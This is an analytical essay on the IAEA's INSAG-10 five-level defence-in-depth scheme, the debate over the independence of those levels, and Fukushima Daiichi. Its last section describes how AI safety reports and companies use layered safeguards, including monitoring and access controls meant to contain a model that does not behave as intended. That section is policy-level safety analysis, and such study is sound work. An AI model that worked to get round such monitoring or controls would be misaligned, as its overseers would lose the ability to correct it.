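# INSAG-10's five levels of defence in depth: nuclear safety, the dispute over independence, and use in AI safety

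## Where the five levels came from and what each one does

Defence in depth protects people against a hazard with several successive measures, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. The term is most closely associated with nuclear power, where the hazard is the radioactive material that builds up in reactor fuel. Nuclear engineers usually divide a plant's protection into five levels: preventing faults, catching them early, controlling accidents, limiting the damage when control is lost, and protecting people nearby if radioactive material escapes. The classic account of these levels is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a 33-page report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation. Specialists cite the report by its series number, INSAG-10. More recently, writers on AI safety have borrowed the idea.

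### Advice, not a standard

INSAG stands for the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group. The IAEA's Director General created it in 1985, according to the agency's *International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG)* web page, and its members come from regulators, industry, research and universities. Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference* (2022) for the group, they serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. They advise the Director General and recommend the principles on which safety standards should rest. The group that wrote INSAG-10 had fourteen members.

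INSAG-10 does not bind governments. In its foreword, the Director General wrote that "States can be advised, but they cannot be relieved of this responsibility." The IAEA's *Safety principles for nuclear power plants* explained in 1989 that INSAG-3, the 1988 report in which the group first described the five levels, was not an agency safety standard because the agency had not asked member states for comments before publishing it. The standards of the time were also recommendations, but they were internationally agreed and the agency's Board of Governors had adopted them.

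In practice, the advice has had considerable influence. The IAEA took INSAG-10's concepts, terminology and table of levels into its design standard of 2000 and kept the same approach in the 2012 replacement, according to *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017), a set of lecture slides from the agency's safety assessment section. In an addendum on small reactors, *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (IAEA, 2024), INSAG told designers that they should always start from the five levels of 1996.

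### From barriers to levels

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms in its core, which holds the fuel. The fragments, called fission products, are intensely radioactive and keep giving off heat after operators stop the chain reaction, so shutting a reactor down does not by itself make it safe. The levels protect three functions that the plant must perform at all times, which INSAG called the basic safety functions: controlling the power, cooling the fuel and confining the radioactive material.

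"Defence in depth" was originally a military term. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes in the NRC's *Defense in Depth* that the French and German armies of the First World War replaced the single front line with a deep system of connected trenches and strong points. Engineers at Hanford, the American wartime plutonium works, spoke of "lines of defense" for their reactors. Their backup shutdown system had its own backup, which would have wrecked the reactor to save its operators. By Wellock's account, the phrase "defense in depth" first appeared in a nuclear setting at Hanford in 1958, and Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress in 1965.

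INSAG's own history leaves out the trenches and begins with physical barriers. Early designers placed several between the radioactive material and the outside world, so that all of them would have to fail before anyone was harmed. INSAG-10 points out that barriers alone include no means of protecting the barriers. A steel wall, for example, cannot stop the overheating that will eventually breach it. Designers therefore added equipment and procedures to keep the barriers intact, at first in three levels. Conservative design left a margin between the conditions a component would meet and those under which it would fail. Control systems caught abnormal operation before it became an accident. Engineered safety features, such as emergency cooling, dealt with the accidents that happened anyway.

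American documents of the period support this account, though they divide the levels somewhat differently. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) collected sixty years of such documents for the NRC. In 1967 Clifford Beck, a senior regulator, described three lines of defence to a congressional committee: superior quality, systems to stop mishaps from escalating, and systems to limit the consequences. By 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission was using the phrase "three levels of safety". Drouin and her colleagues also observed that these early papers dealt with accidents the designers had planned for and did not mention severe accidents, which go beyond the design and seriously damage the core.

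The first of two severe accidents happened in 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INSAG drew lessons from it about the importance of human error, of how a control room presents information to its staff, and of a containment that stays effective for a long time. Studies of how such accidents unfold also found that, in most cases, a substantial time passes between the first fault and the point at which nobody can save the core, so a prepared crew has time to act. In response, plants added measures against the complete loss of a duplicated system, plans for managing accidents more severe than the plant was designed for, and emergency arrangements on and off the site. They also wrote procedures based on symptoms, so that operators could respond to what their instruments showed without first working out what had broken.

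The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, showed what inadequate defence in depth could lead to. INSAG also learned from it that organisations need an effective regulator and a culture that puts safety first, and that contamination lasting for years calls for planning well beyond the plant site. In 1988, INSAG-3 set out the structure of four barriers and five levels, mostly naming the levels by their means. INSAG-10 elaborated this structure in 1996, defining each level by both its objective and the means of achieving it.

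### Four barriers and five levels

It is easy to confuse the barriers with the levels, because both are layers and both come in a numbered series. A barrier is a physical obstacle. In a water-cooled reactor at power there are typically four:

- the fuel matrix, the solid ceramic material that traps most fission products where they form;
- the cladding, a sealed metal tube around the fuel;
- the boundary of the coolant system, which consists of the reactor vessel and the pipework that carries water through the core;
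- the containment, a strong building with strict limits on how much it may leak under pressure.

A level is a stage of protection, and much of what it includes is not physical, such as operator training or an evacuation plan. Levels 1 to 4 protect the barriers and limit releases, while Level 5 protects the public once radioactive material has passed the barriers.

The barriers do not correspond one to one with the levels. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, engineers at the French utility EDF, stressed this in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (2017) because France had built its first reactors by a "barriers method" and only later merged it with the American concept. They described the barriers as cutting across all the levels. The containment, for instance, confines radioactive substances in every kind of accident and also shields the coolant system from outside hazards, so it is useful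 at the beginning of the sequence as well as at the end. They warned that mixing the two schemes causes confusion, especially about whether the layers are independent.

INSAG summarised the levels in a table, given here in slightly shortened form.

| Level | Objective | Essential means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation |
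| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems; surveillance |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Engineered safety features; accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe plant conditions, halt the accident's progress and limit its consequences | Complementary measures; accident management |
| 5 | Limit the radiological consequences of a significant release | Off-site emergency response |

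Level 1 is the broadest, covering the plant from the choice of site to the end of its life. It includes proven materials, generous margins, preventive maintenance, clear operating instructions and well-trained staff. It also provides the first protection against earthquakes, floods, fires and aircraft crashes. INSAG's list also includes enough time for operators to respond to events, which is a property of the design rather than staffing.

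Level 2 applies when something has gone wrong but there is no accident yet, and it aims to return the plant to normal operation as soon as possible. Some of the protection comes from the physics of the plant, such as a core with high thermal inertia, which heats up slowly. The rest comes from devices such as automatic limits on reactor power and on coolant pressure, temperature and level, and from systems that report faults in the control room. Level 2 also includes regular inspection and testing, which find worn equipment before it fails.

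Level 3 deals with design basis accidents, the accidents that the plant's safety systems exist to control. Because designers cannot analyse every possible accident, they group events into families and analyse the event in each family that would put the greatest load on the plant, such as a broken coolant pipe or a broken steam line. The safety systems that respond have to be very reliable, and INSAG listed principles for achieving this. Three of them recur throughout the literature, and *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) explains them with pumps. Redundancy means having several pumps where one would do. Independence, in this narrow sense, means giving each pump its own pipes and its own compartment. Diversity means driving some pumps with electric motors and others with steam, so that one design flaw does not stop them all. INSAG also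 asked for automation, at least in the first phase of an accident, when people are most likely to make mistakes.

Level 4 deals with conditions beyond those the plant's designers planned for. The cause may be the loss of every duplicate of a safety system at once, or an extremely unlikely event such as a severe flood. The staff matter more than the equipment at this level. They diagnose the state of the plant, restore what they can and use whatever is available, including equipment not installed for safety purposes. INSAG's examples of hardware that exists only for this level are vents that filter the gas leaving the containment and, in boiling water reactors, an inert atmosphere inside the containment to prevent hydrogen from burning. The standard is looser than at the earlier levels. Operators have to keep the likelihood of severe core damage, and the size of any release, as low as is reasonably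 achievable given economic and social factors.

Level 5 is largely outside the plant operator's control. Public authorities collect information about radiation exposures and decide on protective action, with advice from the operator and the regulator. INSAG expected that nobody would ever need these measures, but held that dismissing them would contradict the whole concept of defence in depth.

### A broken pipe, level by level

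A hypothetical accident in a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, shows how the levels follow one another. Pumps drive water at high pressure through the reactor's core and on to the steam generators, where the water transfers its heat to a separate circuit. The accident begins in one of the pipes that carry water from the core.

*Level 1.* The designers specify a tough steel and a pipe wall thicker than the expected loads require. The manufacturer uses a qualified process and tests the result, and inspectors look for corrosion over the following decades. If they all do their work well, there will almost certainly be no accident.

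*Level 2.* Suppose a crack forms anyway. A periodic inspection may find it. If not, water begins to seep out, instruments detect the loss and an alarm sounds in the control room. The normal control systems can replace the lost coolant while the operators shut the reactor down in an orderly way, and then the pipe is repaired.

*Level 3.* Suppose instead that the pipe breaks before anyone acts, and water escapes faster than the normal systems can replace it. This is a loss-of-coolant accident, which the plant has safety systems to handle. The reactor protection system automatically inserts the control rods, which stops the chain reaction, and starts the emergency cooling pumps, because the fission products are still producing heat. The containment fills with steam and holds it. The owners have lost a great deal of money, but the fuel remains covered with water and the public is unharmed.

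*Level 4.* If every emergency pump fails, the crew have some time before the core is beyond saving. Their first task is to get a pump working or find another way to cool the fuel. INSAG's example of improvisation is to feed the second circuit of the steam generators from any source of fresh water. With a small break, this would still draw heat out of the core and gain time for repairs. If the fuel still melts, the priority becomes keeping the containment intact. The crew cool it and relieve the pressure through filtered vents if the plant has them.

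*Level 5.* If the containment leaks, the authorities measure radioactivity in the surrounding area, tell people to stay indoors or leave, and keep contaminated food off the market. They can do this in time only if they have already planned and rehearsed it.

The example also shows how barriers differ from levels. The pipe is part of the third barrier, so that barrier has already failed when Level 3 begins. By the end of Level 4, the melting fuel has destroyed two more, leaving only the containment while the crew are still fighting the accident. The example also generously assumes that whatever broke the pipe did not damage the pumps, harm the crew or block the evacuation routes. INSAG called this independence of the levels a key element of the scheme, and critics have questioned it most.

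### Why prevention comes first

INSAG's strategy gave priority to preventing accidents over limiting their consequences. Staff know a plant's normal operating condition well. Once the plant departs from that condition, its performance generally deteriorates, so later measures have to work in a plant that is in worse condition and less familiar. Preventive measures are therefore generally more effective and more predictable. INSAG-10 also mentions protecting the owner's ability to keep producing electricity as a motive for prevention.

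The priority on prevention predates 1996. Drouin and colleagues record that a study group reporting to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1969 endorsed defence in depth but asked for the greatest emphasis on the first line. The Three Mile Island accident showed the limits of that position, and the NRC's inquiry into its lessons stated in 1979 that any level of prevention is limited in what it can achieve. Systems and operators interact in unforeseen ways, and a shared fault may go undetected.

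INSAG's second argument for keeping the later levels strong was that very low accident probabilities are hard to confirm. It thought designers of future plants could bring the probability of severe core damage below 10<sup>-5</sup> per plant per year, or one such event in 100,000 years of operation. But it doubted that anyone could confirm much smaller figures with the methods and operating experience available. It therefore considered better mitigation essential, and set a further target that a major release requiring a rapid response outside the site should be at least ten times less likely than severe core damage. Of the two ways to read the priority on prevention, the sounder seems to me to be that engineers should put their first effort there without neglecting the other levels.

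### What the levels presuppose

Three conditions apply to every level, and INSAG called them basic prerequisites.

The first is conservatism, which means assuming the worse case when in doubt and leaving a margin. It applies mainly to Levels 1 to 3. At Levels 4 and 5, INSAG allowed more use of best estimates, the most realistic forecasts available. This makes sense because a crew in the middle of an accident needs to know what is probably happening, and a deliberately pessimistic calculation could lead them to work on the wrong problem.

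The second prerequisite is quality assurance. A level can fail if the welds are bad or the plant was not built as drawn, so organisations need a systematic way to check both, and to check that operation and maintenance follow the design.

The third, safety culture, is a term that came into use after Chernobyl. It refers to the attitudes and habits of organisations and individuals that give safety the attention it deserves ahead of other goals. INSAG wanted staff to question and learn, and managers to discourage complacency. It expected this of designers, manufacturers, maintenance firms and government bodies as well as control room staff.

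All three prerequisites apply at every level. This makes them powerful, but it also means that a company with a poor safety culture is likely to have poor maintenance, accident training and emergency drills at the same time.

Under paragraph 23 of INSAG-10, having several elements of defence does not justify continuing to operate a plant without one of them. All the elements should normally be available when the plant is at power, and an appropriate number at other times. These rules guard against a misuse that the scheme invites, since an operator under commercial pressure may reason that a plant with five levels can run for a while on four. The IAEA later included the first rule in its design standard and, as Yllera shows, added that operators must keep all levels available at all times and justify any relaxation for a specific mode of operation.

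The phrase "at other times" includes shutdown, when staff open up equipment for maintenance, some safety systems are out of service and the containment may not be fully closed. INSAG admitted that designers had long given most of their attention to accidents at full power and had applied the levels less systematically to shutdown. Some analysts had examined shutdown using probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which calculates how often combinations of failures would lead to core damage or a release. They found that shutdown's contribution to the frequency of core damage was of the same order of magnitude as that of operation.

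The other rule, in paragraph 43, is that designers may not use accident management at Level 4 to excuse design deficiencies at earlier levels. Without this rule, every improvement in emergency equipment could justify spending less on pipes and pumps, and the added layers would not make the plant safer. INSAG applied similar reasoning to daily operation. When a later level catches a fault, staff must still search for the root cause, and they should look hardest at events that could have affected more than one level.

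## Whether the levels can fail independently

Two levels are independent if the failure of one neither causes the failure of the other nor makes it more likely. INSAG-10, published by the IAEA in 1996, set the general objective that failures at one level, or even at several, should not spread to later levels. But a single event can also cause several failures directly, without one leading to another, which engineers call a common cause failure. For example, a flood may disable the normal power supply, the emergency generators and the control room instruments within minutes.

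### INSAG's case and its exceptions

INSAG used redundancy, diversity and physical separation to make the safety systems within Level 3 reliable. It gave much less detail on how to separate one level from the next, though it asked for more independence between levels in future plants.

One argument for independence was that it makes the levels' reliability easier to test. If several independent levels stand between a fault and a release, each needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can observe how often it fails. If the levels are fewer, or depend on one another, each has to be far more reliable, and its failures are too rare to provide much data. Under a standard statistical rule, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. A fleet of 100 reactors, with the system tested monthly at each, would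 complete these in two and a half years. To show that a system fails less than once in a million demands, the same fleet would need 2,500 years.

INSAG acknowledged that, in practice, the levels are not always independent. Fires, floods and earthquakes can both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it. INSAG wanted plants to take special precautions against these hazards. For fire, the precautions were prevention, early detection and a layout that physically separates duplicate safety systems.

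Independent levels are not feasible against some events. The reactor vessel holds the core and the water that cools it, so if the vessel suddenly burst, the emergency pumps could not refill it. INSAG's answer was to take several precautions against a burst, such as careful choice of steel, regular inspection and extra design margin. This approach, which Veneau and colleagues say is known in Britain as "incredibility of failure", amounts to relying on a very strong Level 1.

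Human error can also be a common cause of failure. INSAG was particularly concerned about errors of commission, in which operators take a wrong action rather than omit a required one. It wrote that such errors had triggered common cause failures at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

INSAG-10 lists common cause effects, along with software reliability and safety culture, among the things that probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) has difficulty quantifying. INSAG therefore expected designers to limit common cause effects through fixed design rules that do not rely on calculated probabilities. This approach is sensible, but PSA is still weakest at measuring the effects that matter most for independence.

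### What one flood does to the numbers

A simplified calculation with illustrative figures shows how much is at stake. Suppose that a plant has one abnormal event a year. Level 2 fails to contain such events 1 time in 100, Level 3 fails 1 time in 1,000 and Level 4 fails 1 time in 10. The figures for Levels 3 and 4 are close to the typical values that Veneau and colleagues give, while they would expect Level 2 to do better. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

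1 per year × 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000 per year

Accidents at the plant would get past Level 3 once in 100,000 years and cause a large release once in a million years. These frequencies equal INSAG's targets for severe core damage and major releases in future plants.

A flood that happens once in 10,000 years and disables all three levels would add 100 releases per million years, compared with one from all the independent failures together. The table shows what various improvements would achieve with the flood included.

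| Case | Large releases per million years |
|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 1 |
| With the flood | 101 |
| With the flood, Level 3 ten times more reliable | 100.1 |
| With the flood, Levels 2, 3 and 4 all ten times more reliable | 100.001 |
| With the flood, but Level 4 out of its reach | 11 |

Making every level ten times more reliable reduces the total risk by about 1 per cent, but moving Level 4 out of the flood's reach reduces it by almost 90 per cent, even though Level 4 still fails 1 time in 10.

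With the flood included, accidents get past Level 3 about 110 times in a million years, and 101 of these end in a release. Level 4 therefore fails in more than nine out of ten of the accidents that need it, although engineers who tested it on its own, in dry conditions, would still find a failure rate of 1 in 10.

The flood in the example disables everything, which is a deliberately harsh assumption. A real flood may leave some equipment working, as happened in Japan in 2011.

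### Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, had six boiling water reactors. Three were running on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck offshore. According to the IAEA Director General's 2015 report on the accident, the plant at first responded as designed. The running reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake cut all off-site power, and the emergency diesel generators started in all six units. The Level 3 safety systems were working, even though normal operation had failed.

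The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes later, and the sea walls, built for a height of 5.5 metres, held it back. About ten minutes after that, a second wave ran up to 14 or 15 metres. It wrecked the shoreline pumps that supplied seawater for cooling and flooded the lower floors of the buildings, which contained much of the electrical equipment. Only one of the thirteen emergency generators kept supplying power. In Units 1, 2 and 4 the water also reached the batteries, and the operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer tell how much water was in their reactors.

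The generators show how diversity can fail. Three of the thirteen were air-cooled, so they did not need the seawater pumps, and the flood appears to have left them undamaged. But two of them sent their power through switchgear in a basement that flooded. The third belonged to Unit 6 and stood in a separate building on higher ground, and its connections stayed intact. It kept Unit 6 cool and eventually, through a line between the units, Unit 5 too.

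The crews of Units 1 to 3 had to fall back on Level 4. They prepared to pump in water with fire engines and other low-pressure equipment, but water could not enter a reactor until the pressure inside it fell. The relief valves at Unit 1 needed electric power and compressed air, and the plant had lost both. The core there was damaged four to five hours after the tsunami, but the first water went in after about twelve hours. The fuel in all three reactors eventually melted, and all three containments failed.

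The IAEA concluded that the flood had challenged the first three levels at once and caused common cause failures at each. As a result, the means for Level 4 were not available when the crews needed them. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), a group of senior regulators was harsher, finding "no independent effectiveness" in the systems for the first four levels.

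Level 5 was also impaired. Japan had separate arrangements for nuclear emergencies and natural disasters, but no coordinated plan for both at once. The earthquake and tsunami had damaged transport and communications, which hampered the evacuation. Staff struggled to open the emergency centre five kilometres from the plant, and rising radiation forced them to leave it within days.

Layers that share a weakness can still delay an accident, and at Fukushima the delay gave some people time to leave. Unit 2's steam-driven cooling system, designed to run for at least four hours, ran for about 68 hours without battery power or any action by the operators. The authorities began evacuating the nearest residents on the evening of 11 March, several hours before the first signs of a release.

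The flood could also have been foreseen. Between 2007 and 2009 the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), ran trial calculations with a newer model of offshore earthquakes and got a wave of around 15 metres. TEPCO asked an engineering society to review the models but took no interim precautions, and the regulator did not demand any. The plant had also had a warning in 1991, when a corroded pipe at Unit 1 leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour and some of it got into the room with the emergency power equipment. TEPCO's probabilistic assessments nevertheless left out common cause failures from flooding.

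### The critics

Vitázková and Cazzoli (2014), in *The Principle Of Defence-in-Depth In The Perspective Of Probabilistic Safety Analyses*, objected that INSAG's description includes probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) only as an afterthought. They compared real accidents with PSA results to ask whether some levels might be a reason for concern rather than a protection.

They are right that INSAG gave PSA a supporting role. INSAG recommended it for finding weaknesses and checking the balance between levels, and noted that regulators generally did not treat numerical targets as requirements. But a larger role for PSA would not have helped at Fukushima if the analysts had still left out the flood. In the example above, an analyst who left out the flood would report one release in a million years, about a hundredth of the true frequency. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of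 precursor accidents in nuclear power*, considered PSA defective as a measure of absolute overall risk and recommended supplementing it with statistical experience. That would expose a large error, although severe accidents are so rare that there is little data on them.

The EDF engineers worried instead that people would ask for the wrong kind of independence. Veneau and colleagues pointed out that barriers cannot be fully independent. For example, a break in the coolant system can damage the fuel cladding, and the tubes in a steam generator are part of both the coolant boundary and the containment. The engineers regarded barriers as independent enough if no credible event could make all of them fail.

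EDF's engineers argued that independence between the levels should not be an absolute principle. Giving each level its own cooling and ventilation would add much complexity without an obvious benefit. Systems in continuous use are also more reliable than those that start only on demand. Some things, such as the containment, cannot realistically be duplicated, and current designs have only two or three types of control electronics to share among the levels. The engineers proposed examining each cause that could defeat Level 3 and making sure it did not also defeat Level 4. EDF has an interest in avoiding expensive extra systems, and its engineers mentioned cost, but their argument about complexity does not depend on it.

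The sociologist Charles Perrow had made a more general version of that argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that each safeguard added to a complex plant is one more part that can interact with the others in ways nobody expected. An unexpected interaction occurred at Fukushima, although an added safeguard didn't cause it. Hydrogen from Unit 3 travelled through shared ventilation into the Unit 4 building and exploded there, even though Unit 4's reactor had no fuel in it.

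The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pointed out in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) that when a system has several defences, a breach of one usually has no visible effect. People under pressure to save money or effort can therefore weaken one defence after another over years of operation without anyone noticing. INSAG's rule about searching for root causes helps only when someone sees a fault, and a backup that has stopped working may stay hidden until a test or an accident.

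In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), on security at nuclear facilities, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that backups can change how people behave. People may shirk when they expect somebody else to catch a mistake, and organisations that feel safer may take more risks. There was certainly overconfidence in Japan before the Fukushima accident. In the foreword to the IAEA's 2015 report, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano*, Director General Yukiya Amano described a widespread assumption that an accident of this size was "simply unthinkable". The IAEA found that this faith in the plants' design had discouraged organisations from questioning their safety. This supports Sagan's account only in part, because the IAEA did not establish that having several levels caused the overconfidence.

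Rasmussen's and Sagan's arguments matter for the calculation because they apply even without a flood. If careless habits make each of the three levels three times as likely to fail, releases become 27 times as frequent.

### The official reply

After the accident, the IAEA held that the concept "remains valid" and that plants had to implement it better. It asked for adequate independence, redundancy and diversity at all levels, stronger protection against hazards, and more attention to limiting the consequences of accidents.

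Japan set up a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, in 2012, and its rules took effect the following year. The rules strengthened measures against losing all safety functions to a common cause, including new evaluations of earthquakes and tsunamis, and added measures for severe accidents. Inagaki and Ohtani (2016) noted in *Concept of Defence-in-Depth Against External Events in Japan* that the authorities have also applied the new requirements in licensing existing reactors.

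The IAEA's design standard, SSR-2/1, states that the levels "shall be independent as far as is practicable". The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency booklet, written by regulators, accepts that complete independence may not be possible and describes a more specific test. Equipment at one level should work regardless of what happens to equipment at other levels, and regardless of the event that started the accident. Most of the generators at Fukushima would have failed the second part of this test, because the earthquake that made them necessary also set off the tsunami that disabled them.

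The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) has more detailed expectations for new reactors. As Veneau and colleagues explain, WENRA recommends dedicated systems for accidents in which the core melts, so that Level 4 does not depend on equipment that has already failed. It also divides Level 3 into one part for accidents that begin with a single fault and another that uses additional safety features to handle multiple failures before the core melts.

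In 2024 INSAG published INSAG-28, its addendum on small modular reactors, which are compact units that an owner can install in groups. Some of their designers claim that severe accidents would be about ten times rarer than INSAG's targets for large plants. INSAG-28 keeps all five levels and cautions designers against thinking that they can eliminate any of them. INSAG also warned that small reactors might be more prone to common cause failures, because several on one site may share a control room or a reactor pool, and a compact design may use one system for several purposes. An emergency zone sized for the failure of a single unit would be too small for an event that damages several.

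This reply is largely convincing for floods and earthquakes. Engineers can estimate these hazards, at least roughly, and move or seal the equipment. The surviving generator at Unit 6 shows that location can determine whether equipment survives, and the calculation shows why protecting one level from a shared hazard can achieve more than improving all of them.

The reply is less satisfactory on how much independence is enough. "As far as is practicable" sets no minimum, so a designer and a regulator can both accept a shared system on the grounds that separating it would be too difficult. Requiring complete separation would bring the complexity that Perrow and the EDF engineers warned about. The EDF proposal to trace each cause from Level 3 to Level 4 seems a better test because it puts the effort where a shared failure would do the most harm, but it works only for causes that somebody has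 thought of. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International observed that after each of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, attention tended to go to the sequence of events that had just occurred. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency booklet goes beyond those sequences to cover digital controls that operate across several levels, counterfeit parts and maintenance errors.

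The reply is weakest on organisations. The same booklet recognises that human and organisational factors can act as a common cause, and lists them as needing further work. Weightman (2013), in *Fukushima*, a set of slides for an IAEA conference, called the accident a failure of "institutional defence in depth". This seems a fair description of the years before 2011. Better separation of pumps and generators would protect a plant from many floods, but someone still has to decide which floods to plan for. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO was responsible for protecting the generators, assessing the risks and training the crews, and in all three it failed to prepare for the wave in its own trial calculation.

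## How AI safety writers have used the idea

In July 2021, Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at the foundation Open Philanthropy, advised researchers to study how other high-stakes industries use defence in depth. A footnote to his essay, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, cites INSAG-10 alongside works on chemical plants, aviation, surgery and port security. It also lists seventeen possible layers for a high-stakes AI project, including secure hardware for a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does), background checks on staff, whistleblowing policies and backup plans for the other sixteen layers.

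### What Ee and colleagues took from INSAG-10

Muehlhauser also suggested the topic to the researchers who went on to borrow most directly from INSAG-10, and shared some notes with them. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) reprinted INSAG's table of five levels and asked how much of the nuclear approach would suit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where they worked, published the report in October 2023, and it appeared again as a preprint in August 2024.

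Ee and colleagues open with an accident in January 1961, when an American B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear weapons. One of them began its detonation sequence. That weapon had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, and only a low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Ee and colleagues conclude that it is dangerous to rely on one layer, or even a handful. But the accident is at least as good an argument for making layers independent, because it removed three of the four at once.

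Some AI safety writers took the principles of independence, diversity and redundancy from nuclear practice. They applied independence to whole layers, and their example of what to avoid was the Fukushima tsunami, which disabled several layers at once.

They did not think AI developers should copy the nuclear scheme, partly because reactors are hardware and AI systems are software. A pump wears out at a rate engineers can measure, and an identical spare can then replace it. Software fails because of flaws in its design, and a copy has the same flaws. A second copy of a content filter, for instance, would misread the same requests as the first. Design flaws also make it hard to estimate how often an AI safeguard will fail.

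Reactors come in a few well-understood designs, and their accidents usually follow one course, in which the core melts and radioactive material then escapes. This regularity lets engineers put the levels in order. AI systems and the ways they fail vary much more.

The remaining difference, which they credited to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is that operators can put a reactor into a safe state by shutting it down. This contrast seems weaker than the other two. The reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically, but their cores still melted. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off access to it, which may be a better safe state than a reactor has. But the company cannot shut the model down if people have already downloaded the weights.

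### The turn to cybersecurity

Ee and colleagues preferred cybersecurity as a model because its defenders also face systems that change quickly, threats they cannot list in advance and opponents who look for weak points. They noted that researchers disclosed about 20,000 new vulnerabilities in common software each year. Security specialists have never settled on one set of layers. Some use physical, technical and administrative measures as the layers, while others protect successive zones of a network.

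The researchers thought this variety suited a changing field, and proposed three approaches for AI developers to combine:

- a functional approach, which lists the safety activities an organisation must perform, based on a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology;
- a lifecycle approach, which assigns safety work to each phase from planning a model to operating it;
- a threat-based approach, which catalogues the methods attackers use.

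The researchers note a drawback of this choice in a footnote. A common cybersecurity definition of defence in depth conveys the need for layers, but puts less emphasis than nuclear safety does on avoiding single points of failure. When the researchers tried out the functional and lifecycle approaches on the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House in July 2023, they did not check whether the layers were independent, which is the principle at the centre of the nuclear dispute. They explained, fairly, that the field was too young and the commitments too brief for that standard.

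The exercise did find other gaps. The companies had promised plenty of testing, but they had not tied a bad result to a decision about release, and they had said little about responding to incidents after release. Companies have since filled some of these gaps. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least twelve companies with published safety frameworks, and more than half of these frameworks were announced that year. The frameworks commonly set thresholds of dangerous capability that trigger stronger protection, though many of the measures are voluntary.

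Later writers have cited the 2023 report, but mostly for the general principle. INSAG's five levels have largely dropped out of the discussion.

### Slices of Swiss cheese

AI safety writers now usually explain defence in depth with the "Swiss cheese" model of the British psychologist James Reason. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. A hazard that passes through a hole in one slice will usually hit the solid part of the next. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from mistakes by people at the controls, and others from conditions that designers and managers created long before the accident.

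Many writers treat the Swiss cheese model and defence in depth as the same thing, as the blog post *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) does in passing. INSAG-10 describes something more specific, because its levels come in order and Level 4 is needed only when Level 3 has failed. In the Swiss cheese model, all the slices face the same hazard and their order doesn't matter.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the standard example in AI safety, comparing safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which fully prevents infection but which together reduce it substantially. People use these measures at the same time, without waiting for one to fail before starting another. Each counts as a separate slice in the Swiss cheese model, but in INSAG's terms all three belong mainly to Level 1, and hospital treatment would belong to a later level.

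The Swiss cheese picture can also make the layers look automatically independent, because drawings of it usually scatter the holes. Reason's account does not guarantee that independence. A manager who cuts the maintenance budget may weaken every layer.

### What recent documents ask for

The International AI Safety Reports are the most prominent example of this looser borrowing. Governments started the series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The 2025 report suggested "multiple independent and overlapping layers". The update that November named four layers: training methods that limit undesired behaviour, filters and other controls on the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm. Bengio and colleagues illustrated the layers with a Swiss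 cheese diagram and did not ask in that passage for them to be independent.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) again include independence, describing "layers of independent safeguards" that combine technical, organisational and societal measures. They cite Ee's report for the definition and, elsewhere, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide for the general principle, so they keep a link to nuclear safety. But their definition gives developers no test of independence like the one nuclear regulators have outlined.

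*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) grew out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from eleven countries. It credits its defence-in-depth model to the 2025 International AI Safety Report and uses the model to sort research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The areas overlap, and the introduction does not require them to be independent. This is reasonable for a research agenda, but the areas are not layers in INSAG's sense. Risk assessment does not prevent harm by itself, and INSAG did not count the nuclear equivalent, probabilistic safety assessment, as a level.

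AI companies use the term mainly for layers they control themselves. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) lists defence in depth among the company's principles and mentions nuclear power as a field with a similar approach. OpenAI trains its models to behave safely and backs up the training with monitoring and information security. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the safety of advanced AI describes two lines of defence against a model that does not behave as intended. Training and oversight should prevent the problem, and monitoring and access controls should limit the harm if those fail. This is close to INSAG's reasoning, because the second line is designed on the assumption that the first has failed.

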